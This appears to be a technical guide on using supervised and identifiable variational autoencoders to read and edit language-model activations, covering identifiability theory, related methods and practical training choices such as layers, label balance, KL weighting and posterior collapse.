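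For someone starting with a language model's activations and a few binary labels, direct supervision is probably the sensible first choice. It uses the same coordinates for reading and editing, has few parts that can go wrong, and has already been tried on a language model. If the free coordinates also hold label information, an adversary is the obvious addition. The characteristic-capturing VAE is worth the added complexity when the user cares about what sort of praise a sentence contains and has enough varied examples to learn it from.

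| Purpose | Design | What the user edits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a label that is already known | Conditional VAE | The label passed to the decoder | The decoder ignores the label |
| Learn from many unlabelled activations, with one label and few classes | M2 | The label passed to the decoder | Cost doubles with each binary label, and details of the label stay in $z$ |
| Read and edit several labels with simple training | Direct supervision | One coordinate per label | The free coordinates hold a second copy of the label |
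| Find out what a classifier ignores | Direct supervision, as in Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez | The free coordinates | The model's own classifier is a lenient judge |
| Vary the kind or degree of a property, or copy it from another example | Characteristic-capturing VAE | A block of latents per label | The block absorbs whatever occurs together with the label |
| Classify reliably when another known factor changes | DIVA | A block per known factor | More weights to tune, and the remainder can still reveal the factors |
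| Keep a label out of the rest of the latent | Conditional subspace VAE | A point in the label's plane | The penalty also removes or displaces correlated factors |

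## What labels do and do not guarantee about the recovered factors

A latent is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine it up to harmless changes, such as reordering the coordinates or rescaling each one. Without identifiability, two training runs can fit the same activations equally well but produce coordinates that represent different things. Labels can remove some of this ambiguity, but how much depends on where they enter the model.

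### Why fitting the data is not enough

An ordinary autoencoder allows any invertible change of its latent. The standard normal prior of a variational autoencoder excludes most such changes, because stretching or shifting the latent would alter its distribution. It doesn't exclude rotations. In two dimensions the prior density is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_1^2+z_2^2)\right)$$

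which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation $R$ preserves that distance, so $z' = Rz$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$. If $g$ is the original decoder, a new decoder $g'(z') = g(R^\top z')$ undoes the rotation first and then outputs the same activations as before. The prior and the fit to the data are both unchanged.

The coordinates, however, mean something different. Rotating the ideal latent for the four film sentences by 45 degrees gives:

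| Sentence | Original $(z_1, z_2)$ | Rotated $(z_1', z_2')$ |
|---|---|---|
| The film was wonderful | (−2, +2) | (−2.83, 0) |
| The film was dreadful | (−2, −2) | (0, −2.83) |
| Le film était merveilleux | (+2, +2) | (0, +2.83) |
| Le film était affreux | (+2, −2) | (+2.83, 0) |

The first rotated coordinate separates English praise from French complaint and is zero for English complaint and French praise. Neither rotated coordinate represents language or sentiment on its own.

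In practice, training can favour some axes over others. The encoder has a separate noise level for each coordinate and can't express correlated noise, so some rotations make the lower bound worse. But the favoured axes depend on how much precision the decoder needs in each direction, which has no particular connection to what a person would call sentiment.

Changing the prior doesn't solve the problem. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, show that one can convert any set of independent coordinates to standard normal ones, rotate them, and convert them back. They also cite an older result that extends the argument to priors with dependent coordinates. Applied directly to the data, that result would let any single entry of $h$ count as one of the independent factors, a conclusion they call absurd.

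Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this kind of argument into an impossibility theorem. Suppose that $z$ has at least two coordinates and a density that factorises, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, and

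$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

The second property means that changing any one original factor changes every coordinate of $f(z)$. Both $z$ and $f(z)$ can produce the same data, so no method can determine from the data alone which is the true latent. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with infinitely many examples.

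The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but real data may have structure that favours the right latent. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires suitable assumptions about both the model and the data. To test whether existing methods make such assumptions, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six unsupervised methods with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

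Posterior collapse is an extreme case of the same problem. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) tried to split a language model's responses according to a latent "strategy", such as which algorithm the model uses to sort a list. The pretrained model already predicts its own responses, so it could optimize the standard variational objective while ignoring the latent, and training drifted towards that solution. They had to change the objective to get a useful latent. They modelled responses, not activations, but their result shows that the problem also arises with modern language models.

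### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem and colleagues get around the impossibility result by letting the prior depend on something observed, such as a class label. In their identifiable VAE, an activation with label value $y$ would arise as

$$z \sim p(z|y), \qquad h = g(z) + \varepsilon$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $z$. Given the label, the $n$ coordinates of $z$ are independent, and each has a distribution of the form

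$$p(z_i|y) = \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(y)}\exp\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{i,j}(z_i)\,\eta_{i,j}(y)\right]$$

The label affects each coordinate's density only through the $k$ parameters $\eta_{i,j}(y)$ ($Z_i$ only normalizes it). For a Gaussian whose mean $m$ and variance $v$ both depend on the label, $k=2$. The functions $T$ are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$, and the parameters are $m/v$ and $-1/(2v)$.

Their first theorem has four conditions:

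1. The characteristic function of the noise (its Fourier transform) is zero at most on a set of measure zero. Gaussian noise satisfies this.
2. The decoder $g$ is injective, meaning that different latents never give the same noise-free activation.
3. The functions $T_{i,j}$ are differentiable almost everywhere, and for each coordinate they are linearly independent on every set of positive measure. The Gaussian's $z_i$ and $z_i^2$ qualify.
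4. There are $nk+1$ distinct label values $y_0,\dots,y_{nk}$ for which the $nk \times nk$ matrix

$$L = \big(\eta(y_1)-\eta(y_0),\ \dots,\ \eta(y_{nk})-\eta(y_0)\big)$$

is invertible.

The proof shows why $nk+1$ label values are needed. Suppose two models give the same distribution of activations for every label value. Condition 1 makes it possible to remove the noise from both. Taking logarithms then gives one equation per label value, and subtracting the equation for $y_0$ from the others cancels every term that depends on the activation but not on the label. This leaves $nk$ linear equations in the $nk$ quantities $T_{i,j}(z_i)$. If $L$ is invertible, the system has a solution, and the two models' values of $T$ can differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant.

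For one Gaussian coordinate, $nk+1 = 3$. Suppose the label is sentiment with the values negative, neutral and positive, the prior means are −2, 0 and 2, and the variances are 1, 0.5 and 1. The parameter pairs are then $(-2, -0.5)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(2, -0.5)$. Taking negative as the reference gives

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with determinant 2, so the condition holds. If all three variances were 1, the bottom row would be zero and the condition would fail.

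With $n$ such coordinates, $2n+1$ label combinations are needed. The film sentences have two coordinates and four combinations of language and sentiment, one fewer than the five required. Adding Spanish would give six. A latent with 50 coordinates needs 101 combinations, which seven binary labels could supply, since $2^7=128$. But the means and variances must also change across the combinations in 100 linearly independent ways, which is a much stronger requirement than having enough labels.

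A linear map could still mix the factors. A second theorem rules out this mixing when $k \ge 2$, provided that the functions $T$ are twice differentiable and the decoder has all its second-order cross derivatives. Each recovered coordinate is then a function of a single true one, so the factors are known up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. This result doesn't hold for a Gaussian prior in which only the means vary. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that one can then rotate the latents and the means together without changing the data, so the factors can still be mixed.

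In simulations with five true factors and 40 label values, the identifiable VAE reached a mean correlation coefficient above 0.95, while three VAEs without a label-dependent prior failed to recover the factors. This coefficient is the average correlation between each learned coordinate and the true factor it matches best. The simulated data met the theorem's assumptions by design, so the result shows that ordinary training can find the right solution, but not that activations have the required structure.

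### Why direct supervision falls outside the theorem

Direct supervision uses the same prior, $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, for every label, so $\eta(y)$ is constant and every entry of $L$ is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the recovered factors, however many labels the user collects.

The label loss still ties each labelled coordinate to its label. If we rotate the film latents by 45 degrees, two of the four sentences get a language coordinate of zero, and the average language loss rises from 0.13 to 0.38, so the loss rules out this rotation. However, it doesn't determine what else each labelled coordinate encodes.

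The training objective does not tie individual free coordinates to particular factors, because rotating these coordinates among themselves leaves the label loss, the prior and the decoder's best fit unchanged. The same is true of the free coordinates in the characteristic-capturing VAE, because its label-dependent prior covers only the labelled blocks.

The rotation can affect edits even if nobody plans to read the free coordinates. It may differ for each value of the labelled coordinates, because the free coordinates remain standard normal and independent of them either way. Suppose an English sentence with topic $a$ and length $b$ has the free code $(a, b)$, while a French sentence with the same topic and length has that code rotated by 90 degrees, $(-b, a)$. An English sentence with topic 1 and length 0 then has the free code $(1, 0)$. If we change only the language coordinate $z_1$ to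 French, $(1, 0)$ decodes to topic 0 and length −1. The edit has changed the topic and shortened the sentence, even though the language coordinate was perfectly accurate and the free coordinates contained no information about language.

This would require a more complicated decoder, so training may well not produce it. But the objective allows it, and a low loss wouldn't rule it out.

### A test on biological neurons

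The closest precedent for using a label-dependent prior on a network's activity comes from neuroscience. Zhou and Wei (2020), in *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE*, adapted the identifiable VAE to recordings of individual neurons. Their model, pi-VAE, models spike counts with Poisson noise and has a decoder that is injective by construction. The labels describe the animal's behaviour.

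In one experiment, a monkey reached in eight directions while electrodes recorded 192 neurons in its premotor cortex. pi-VAE used the direction as its label and had a latent with four coordinates. The first two coordinates arranged the reaches in roughly the same layout as the physical targets, and the other two followed the movement over time. An ordinary VAE mixed direction with time. From 50 milliseconds of activity, pi-VAE identified the direction 61% of the time, against 47% for a traditional model of how each neuron responds to direction. pi-VAE fit held-out data only slightly better than the ordinary VAE, with an average log-likelihood of −123.0 against −123.4, so one could hardly have told from fit alone how different the two latents were.

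The second experiment gives more convincing evidence. A rat ran along a 1.6-metre track while electrodes recorded 120 neurons in its hippocampus, and the labels were its position and running direction. One of the two latent coordinates followed position. The other fluctuated at about 10 Hz, the frequency of a brain rhythm in a separately recorded electrical signal, even though that rhythm was not one of the labels. Researchers could run a similar check on language models by measuring a property of the text, such as sentence length, leaving it out of the training labels, and looking for a coordinate that tracks it.

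Neither experiment confirms the theorem, though. The monkey model has four coordinates with varying means and variances, so the theorem requires nine label values, but there were only eight directions. The proof for pi-VAE also converts spike counts to zeros and ones and relies on an identifiability result for binary data that Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew because of an error. This gap wouldn't affect network activations, which are continuous. Zhou and Wei acknowledge that the true factors are unknown and that real data may violate the assumptions. Their results suggest that a label-dependent prior can make latents much easier to interpret, even where no proof applies.

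### Identifiability from pairs of texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of texts in place of concept labels. Its model encodes the difference between two texts' activations, $\delta = \tilde h - h$, as a short list of concept changes. The encoder and decoder are linear apart from constant offsets, and training limits how many concepts may change per pair. The model isn't variational, but it comes with a proof and has been tried on real language models.

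The proof assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts, $h = Ac$. It also assumes that the columns of $A$ for the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent, which requires $h$ to have at least as many entries as there are such concepts. Finally, it assumes that the concept changes across all pairs span concept space. Under these assumptions, reconstruction determines the concept changes up to an invertible linear map.

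Sparsity then removes the mixing. If two sentences differ only in language, the change in the ideal latent between them might be $(4, 0)$. A 45-degree rotation turns this into $(2.83, 2.83)$, which has two nonzero coordinates instead of one. Over many pairs, any mixing raises the average number of nonzero changes, so the sparsest latent that still reconstructs the data is the unmixed one, up to the order and scale of its coordinates.

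For each concept, this step needs pairs that keep it fixed and that together include changes in all the other concepts. If language and topic always change together, the pairs provide no way to separate them. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. On-off concepts are a problem because their changes can cancel. For example, if the French text in every pair is a complaint and the English text is praise, the change in language and sentiment might always be $(4, -4)$, and a coordinate that adds the two would not change.

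Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. The scores below are mean correlation coefficients, computed with human concept labels instead of true factors. GemmaScope is a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in two languages | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
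| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies labelled by gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The theory predicts the large advantage on correlated concepts. On the four realistic data sets, the advantage over GemmaScope is smaller, and for refusal it is well within the variation between runs. Linear probes did better on all four, as expected, since they learn from concept labels directly. So the method is most attractive to someone who has suitable pairs but no labels.

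The proof requires one latent coordinate per varying concept. That number is unknown for real text, so Joshi and colleagues instead used as many coordinates as the activation has entries. When they increased the number of coordinates in a separate test, steering became more accurate even though the correlation scores dropped substantially. This makes it harder to attribute good steering to identifiability.

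### Which assumptions can be checked on activations

Counting label values is the easiest check, and we can do it before training. After training an identifiable VAE, we can also compute $L$ from the learned means and variances. If the true model met the condition and the fit were perfect, the learned matrix would be invertible, so a nearly singular one may mean that the condition fails or the fit is poor.

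Whether the factors are independent given the label can be partly tested. Among French praise, for instance, the inferred coordinates for topic and length should be uncorrelated, and a correlation between them would mean the model's prior is wrong. But the true factors may be dependent even if the inferred coordinates are uncorrelated, because the theorem's guarantee holds only when its assumptions do.

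The noise assumption looks doubtful for activations. A language model computes the same activation every time for the same text, so the "noise" is whatever the latent leaves out. We can test whether the reconstruction error varies with $z$. I expect it does, because some kinds of sentence are harder to compress than others.

For the linear assumption behind sparse shift autoencoders, the four film sentences provide a simple test. If language and sentiment add linearly, and switching language changes the same concepts by the same amount in both cases, then

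$$h_{\text{merveilleux}} - h_{\text{wonderful}} \approx h_{\text{affreux}} - h_{\text{dreadful}}$$

A large discrepancy over many such quadruples would count against linearity, or at least against the choice of sentences.

Injectivity is harder to guarantee. An architecture like pi-VAE's makes the learned decoder injective, but the unknown process that produced the activations must be injective too. If a language model computes the same activation for two texts that differ in some factor, no encoder can recover that factor from $h$, and we can detect this problem only for factors we have labeled.

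Another useful check is to train the model several times with different random seeds and match up the latent coordinates across runs. If well-fitted runs still disagree after matching, the data and objective haven't determined the latent coordinates. Agreement is weaker evidence that the coordinates are right, because the runs share an architecture and could all converge on the same wrong axes.

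## Preparing the data and training the model

Before training, researchers have to decide which activations to save, how to label them and which examples to hold back for testing. Mistakes in these choices can produce a model that scores well but has learned the wrong thing, and adjusting the loss afterwards won't fix them.

### Choosing the layer, site and token

A quick way to choose a layer is to train a linear probe for each label at every layer and see where the probes predict the labels best. Middle layers often do well. In *AlignSAE*, for example, the share of inputs for which the correct labelled feature responded most strongly rose from 24% at layer 0 of GPT-2 to 100% at layer 6. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, sets a good standard for making the selection. It compares layers, token positions and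 regularisation strengths on validation data, then tests only the best combination, once, on separate data. Trying 32 layers and reporting the best test score would overstate the accuracy, because some layers will do well by luck.

A probe can show that a label is readable at a layer, but the model may already have used the information before that layer, so anyone who plans to edit the latent should keep a few candidate layers.

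The choice of activations within the layer also matters. Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward network (MLP), and both add their outputs to the residual stream. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream gets everything the later layers will receive at that position. Shu and colleagues trained theirs on MLP outputs, each of which is a single contribution to the stream. Editing the language in an MLP output doesn't change what earlier layers have already added about language.

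The choice of token can make the labels wrong. A typical language model computes each activation from the current token and the ones before it, so "The film was wonderful" and "The film was dreadful" have identical activations at "The", "film" and "was". If every token gets its sentence's sentiment label, those three activations enter the training set twice with opposite labels, and no encoder can fit both. Using only the activation at the last word avoids this.

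Averaging over the sentence keeps the information but dilutes it. With one token per word, the difference between the two sentences' averages is a quarter of the difference at the last word. An average makes more sense for a property of a whole text, such as style. *DimSteer* (2026), which looks for adjustable dimensions of writing style, averages the layer-21 activations over all the tokens of a generated text. But the language model doesn't compute that average at any position, so the outputs of a decoder trained on averages don't belong at any single token. *AlignSAE* gives both the final question token and mean pooling as its choice, and the two could produce quite different autoencoders.

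Saving the activation at every token gives the most data. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with 128-token passages. At that length, 10,000 passages would give 1.28 million activations. A supervised model can use all of them for reconstruction and apply the label loss only at tokens where the label is already evident.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and found that adding an instruction to assess the statement changed how well probes trained on arithmetic worked on factual statements. So if the autoencoder will later run on chat conversations, its training activations should come from text in the same chat format.

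### Centring and scaling

In some networks, a few entries of the activation are large and almost constant across all tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found such entries in the layers where sparse autoencoders ended up with many dead features, which never activate. The share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95% across models. Language models had comparatively few, and each one in the study had a setting that left none. A dense variational autoencoder has no sparse features that could die, but it still has to reproduce the constant entries.

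Suppose one entry has mean 50 and standard deviation 0.5, while the others have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean of 50 contributes 2,500 to the squared length of every activation, regardless of the text. Subtracting the mean activation removes this contribution.

Dividing the whole activation by a single number is probably the safer way to scale it. Dividing each entry by its own standard deviation would double the size of errors in the entry above compared with errors elsewhere, although the frozen model's later layers are no more sensitive to that entry than before. A convenient divisor makes the average variance per entry 1, so an activation with 4,096 entries has a total variance of 4,096. The mean and the divisor should come from the training examples only, and both need to be saved because a decoded activation has to return to its original scale before it goes back into the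 model.

### Exclusive classes or independent flags

Some labels exclude each other, such as French, English and Spanish for a short sentence. Others can occur together, such as French and positive. For exclusive classes, the usual classifier is the softmax, which turns the coordinates into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(y=k) = \frac{e^{z_{c,k}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{c,j}}}$$

With coordinates $(2, 0, 0)$ for the three languages, the classifier gives French a probability of 0.79. Coordinates of $(5, 3, 3)$ give the same probability, because the classifier's output depends only on the differences between coordinates. The French coordinate alone therefore doesn't determine the probability of French, although the KL term favours values near zero.

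For independent flags, each coordinate has its own sigmoid, so a value of 2 always means a probability of 0.88. This makes the values easier to interpret, but it allows impossible combinations. If a user switches on French and forgets to switch off English, the decoder receives a code for a sentence in both languages. *AlignSAE* uses a softmax because each of its questions is about one relation, such as birthplace or employer. Shu and colleagues use sigmoids throughout, even for a set of 30 prompt categories where each prompt belongs to only one. When there are two exclusive values, one sigmoid coordinate is enough, as in the film example.

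If nobody checked a sentence for sarcasm, the loss should skip the sarcasm term for that sentence. Setting the label to 0 would mark the sentence as not sarcastic when it might be.

### Counting label combinations

Once the labels exist, the next step is to count how many examples have each combination. A collection of 1,000 film reviews might look like this:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
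| French | 400 | 100 |
| English | 100 | 400 |

Each label is balanced on its own, with 500 examples of each value. But a language coordinate that encoded only sentiment would still be correct for 800 of the 1,000 reviews.

The best remedy is to collect more French complaints and English praise. Another option is to discard examples until each cell has 100, which leaves only 400 reviews. A third is to keep all the data and weight each example in the large cells by 0.625 and each one in the small cells by 2.5, so that every cell has a total weight of 250. Weighting doesn't add information, though, so it can't help with an empty cell. And if the 100 French complaints all come from one website, the model can still learn features specific to that website.

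Ten binary labels have 1,024 combinations, and most collections are too small to include examples of them all. Checking the 45 pairs of labels takes only 180 counts and would reveal most of the serious correlations, although it can miss patterns that involve three labels.

### Splitting by template or source

A random split often puts near-copies of the same example in both training and test data. If "The film was wonderful" is in the training set and "The film was superb" is in the test set, the model may score well just by recognising the pattern "The film was" followed by an adjective. Sentences built from the same template should go into the same part of the split, and so should a sentence and its translation. For text from real sources, the equivalent is to hold out whole websites, authors or data sets.

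*False Sense of Security* (2025) took probes built to detect malicious requests and tested them on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40–80% of these questions as malicious because they had mostly learned trigger words and the typical form of an instruction. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, so choosing a different layer would not have solved the problem.

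*AlignSAE* used two question templates for training and tested on two others with different key words (for example, "alma mater" versus "university"). Accuracy at layer 6 fell from 100% to 91%. This is reassuring, although the new questions were still short, direct and machine-made. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by changing the subject matter. Probes trained on medical data to distinguish true from false statements scored 0.82 on average on statements about city locations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Training on word definitions, which cover many topics, generalised better than training on city locations, so varied training data seems worth some effort.

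### The rare-label trap

A label can easily be present in only 1 of every 30 examples, for instance when 30 equally common categories each have their own yes-or-no label. A classifier that always answers "absent" would then be 96.7% accurate without finding a single case. Shu and colleagues kept coordinates for editing if their accuracy was above 90%, a threshold this classifier would pass.

Accuracy can even rank a useless classifier above a useful one. The table compares two classifiers on 3,000 examples, 100 of which have the label:

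| | Always "absent" | Useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, out of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| False alarms, out of 2,900 | 0 | 145 |
| Accuracy | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on present and absent examples, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%. It doesn't show what share of alarms are correct, which someone who wants to act on each alarm would need to know. For the useful classifier, only 80 of 225 alarms are correct, about 36%.

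The training loss can be misleading in the same way. Predicting a probability of 1/30 for every example gives an average loss of 0.15, which looks low compared with the 0.69 from predicting 0.5 every time. Multiplying the loss on positive examples by 29 gives positive and negative examples equal total weight. But it also makes the model's probabilities too high, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 1 in 30.

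### Setting the three weights

The loss has three parts:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \beta\,D_{KL} + \lambda\,L_{label}$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the labelled coordinates better classifiers but usually makes reconstruction somewhat worse. The values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are hard to interpret without knowing whether the program sums or averages each term of the loss. Many programs average the squared error over the entries of $h$ but sum the KL divergence over the coordinates. With 4,096 entries, averaging divides the reconstruction error by 4,096, which has the same effect on the balance between terms as multiplying both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ by 4,096.

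The variance of the decoder's distribution can determine whether the latent holds any information. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a criterion for posterior collapse. The whole latent collapses when the decoder's variance exceeds the variance of the data in its most variable direction (the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix). In the paper's test on synthetic data, the KL divergence reached zero at the predicted value.

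With a summed squared error, the decoder variance is $\tau^2 = \beta/2$. With an averaged one it is $4{,}096\,\beta/2$. Suppose that $\beta = 0.2$, the total variance is 4,096 and the most variable direction accounts for 5% of it:

| Squared error | Decoder variance | Largest variance in the data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed over entries | 0.1 | 205 | The latent stays informative |
| Averaged over entries | 410 | 205 | Everything collapses |

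With averaging, $\beta$ would have to be below 0.1 here. The criterion applies to models without labels. In a supervised model, the label loss could keep the labelled coordinates active while all the free ones collapsed, and the collapse would not show up in the classification scores.

Summing the label loss over labels gives each label the weight $\lambda$, while averaging it over 50 labels gives each one $\lambda/50$, so adding a label weakens all the others. The scale of $h$ also matters, because doubling $h$ quadruples the squared error. A consistent convention is to sum over entries, coordinates and labels, and to average only over examples.

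### When a coordinate is both a logit and a standard normal latent

A logit is the number that goes into the sigmoid. In direct supervision, each labelled coordinate is a logit that the KL term also pulls towards zero. This conflict is why a coordinate in the film example would settle at about 0.4. For a positive example, if we ignore reconstruction, set both weights to 1 and use only the mean $\mu$, training minimises

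$$-\log s(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2$$

The derivative of the first term is $-(1 - s(\mu))$ and that of the second is $\mu$, so at the minimum

$$\mu = 1 - s(\mu)$$

The solution is $\mu \approx 0.40$, where $s(\mu) \approx 0.60$. Even if the activation makes it certain that the sentence is positive, this loss is lowest when the predicted probability is about 60%.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because 0.60 is on the correct side of 0.5. Noise makes the problem worse. When the encoder also sets the standard deviation, the optimum is about 0.9, so roughly a third of the draws for a positive sentence are negative. If the coordinate helped the decoder, the reconstruction loss would reduce the noise.

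With general weights the condition becomes $\lambda(1-s(\mu)) = \beta\mu$, which gives the ratio needed for any desired probability:

| Probability of the correct label | $\mu$ | Required $\lambda/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 4.4 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 460 |

Shu and colleagues give the two terms equal weights of 0.2, although the effective ratio depends on how their code averages them.

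The conflict is worse for a rare label. To predict a probability of 1/30, the coordinate must be about −3.4, which adds 5.7 nats of KL divergence on nearly every example. A simple remedy is to let the classifier learn a scale and an offset, $s(az + b)$. With $a = 4$ and $b = 0$, a coordinate of 1 gives a probability of 0.98, and its mean adds only 0.5 nats. For the rare label, an offset of −3.4 gives the right base rate when the coordinate is zero. The alternatives are to drop the KL term for the labelled coordinates or to use a prior that depends on the label, as the characteristic-capturing VAE does.

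### Posterior collapse and KL warm-up

Collapse can also happen below the critical variance. At the start of training the decoder hasn't learned to use the latent, so a coordinate incurs a KL penalty and brings no benefit. Training may shut it down before the decoder finds a use for it. KL warm-up avoids this by starting with a weight of zero and raising it gradually. *Var-JEPA* (2026) gives the usual linear schedule, which for a final weight $\beta$ is

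$$\beta(t) = \beta\,\min\left(\frac{t}{T},\,1\right)$$

where $t$ is the training step and $T$ is the length of the warm-up. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the weight at step 2,500 is 0.05. Raval and colleagues used warm-up for their variational autoencoders on language-model activations and also limited the size of the gradients to keep training stable.

Warm-up doesn't change the final objective, so if the final $\beta$ is above the critical value, the latent will appear to work for the first few thousand steps and then collapse. A smaller final $\beta$ fixes this, and *Entropic Auto-Encoding via Implicit Free-Energy Minimization* (2026) also mentions reducing the weight as a known remedy.

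Another remedy, free bits, replaces each coordinate's KL term with

$$\max\big(D_{KL}^{(k)},\,\kappa\big)$$

so that reducing a coordinate's divergence below the floor $\kappa$ brings no reward. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) argues that this suits a standard VAE, where the decoder is the only route from the latent to the output and active coordinates help reconstruction. For a supervised model it has a disadvantage. With 500 free coordinates and a floor of 0.1, the free part of the latent can hold 50 nats without extra penalty, and a balanced binary label needs only 0.69. It may therefore be better to leave the free coordinates without a floor and accept that some will collapse.

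A few very active coordinates can keep the total KL divergence high even when hundreds of others have collapsed, so recording each coordinate's average divergence on validation data is more informative.

*AlignSAE* divides training into different stages, learning to reconstruct first and adding the labels later. Compared with using the labels from the start, this lowered reconstruction error by 38% but also lowered accuracy on held-out questions from 97.0% to 95.4%. The extra stage presumably also increased the total training, which could explain part of the improvement in reconstruction. In a supervised variational autoencoder, the free coordinates could encode the language during the first stage and still encode it after $z_1$ does. *AlignSAE* discourages such copies by penalizing correlations between the labelled and free parts.

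### How many free coordinates

If the model has too few free coordinates, it reconstructs activations poorly, and any extra information in the labelled coordinates can help the decoder a lot. A language coordinate could then also encode part of the topic, as long as its sign still matched the language. Having too many free coordinates makes training slower and leaves more room for leakage.

The variances of the data in its principal directions give a useful starting point. With a linear decoder and a summed squared error, the best model without labels uses one coordinate for each direction whose variance $v$ exceeds $\tau^2 = \beta/2$. That coordinate has an average KL divergence of

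$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{v}{\tau^2}$$

For $\tau^2 = 0.1$, directions with variances of 205, 12 and 0.4 would use 3.8, 2.4 and 0.7 nats, and a direction with variance 0.05 would get no coordinate. If 600 directions have variances above $\tau^2$, any coordinates beyond about 600 would be unused in the linear case. A nonlinear decoder may need fewer. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes the same split between active and inactive coordinates in standard VAEs.

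Someone could then train models with, say, 100, 300 and 600 free coordinates and keep the smallest one whose reconstruction error on validation data is close to the lowest. The published numbers are a poor guide for choosing this number. Shu and colleagues used 2,000 free coordinates. *AlignSAE* used 10,000 or 100,000, but these are sparse features, most of which are inactive on any one input.

### Does the sampling noise help?

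A variational autoencoder differs from an ordinary autoencoder with a penalty on its latent because it draws the latent at random. The random draw is meant to make the latent space smoother, since the decoder has to give similar outputs for all the latents near an encoded example, but the noise also destroys information.

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) tested random sampling of the latent on language-model activations. They started from a Top-K sparse autoencoder, which keeps the $K$ largest entries of its latent and sets the others to zero. Their variational version samples each entry from a Gaussian before this selection and adds a KL term to the loss.

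In a revised version of the study, Baker and Li first turned the sampling off and fixed every standard deviation at 1. The KL term then reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \mu_j^2$, an ordinary squared penalty, so the model should perform like a Top-K autoencoder with that penalty. At first it performed differently, and they traced the whole difference to five implementation details: the KL warm-up, the form of the bias, the initial scale of the decoder, a projection step applied to the gradients and the initial random weights. With only the warm-up, bias and decoder scale matched, the two models still differed in explained variance by 16.5 standard deviations. With all five matched, the remaining difference was not significant across 13 random seeds for each model. Differences between autoencoders from different code bases could therefore easily come from such details instead of the idea under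 test.

They then turned on sampling and let the network learn its own noise levels, and reconstruction got worse. Removing the KL term recovered only 3.9% of the lost reconstruction quality, and they attribute the other 96.1% to sampling.

The selection step explains much of why noise was so harmful. Baker and Li ran the same trained model twice on the same token and compared the two sets of selected features. The overlap, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number in either set, was between 0.075 and 0.29, while chance would give 0.067. In the worst case, the selected features were almost arbitrary. But selection may not be the only cause. They also tried softer methods such as JumpReLU, which keeps every entry above a threshold, and found that the noise changed how many features were active. Among models with equal numbers of active features, those with more stable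 selection did not tend to have better reconstruction.

The original 2025 version attributed the variational model's slightly worse reconstruction to the KL penalty, arguing that the penalty had left the model with only 1,227 live features, against 6,970 in the ordinary one. It ruled out sampling as a cause because it treated the reparameterized sample only as a way to pass gradients through the network. But sampling also adds noise to the latent on every forward pass, which the later experiments found so damaging. The original version changed the sampling and the penalty together, so it could not separate their effects.

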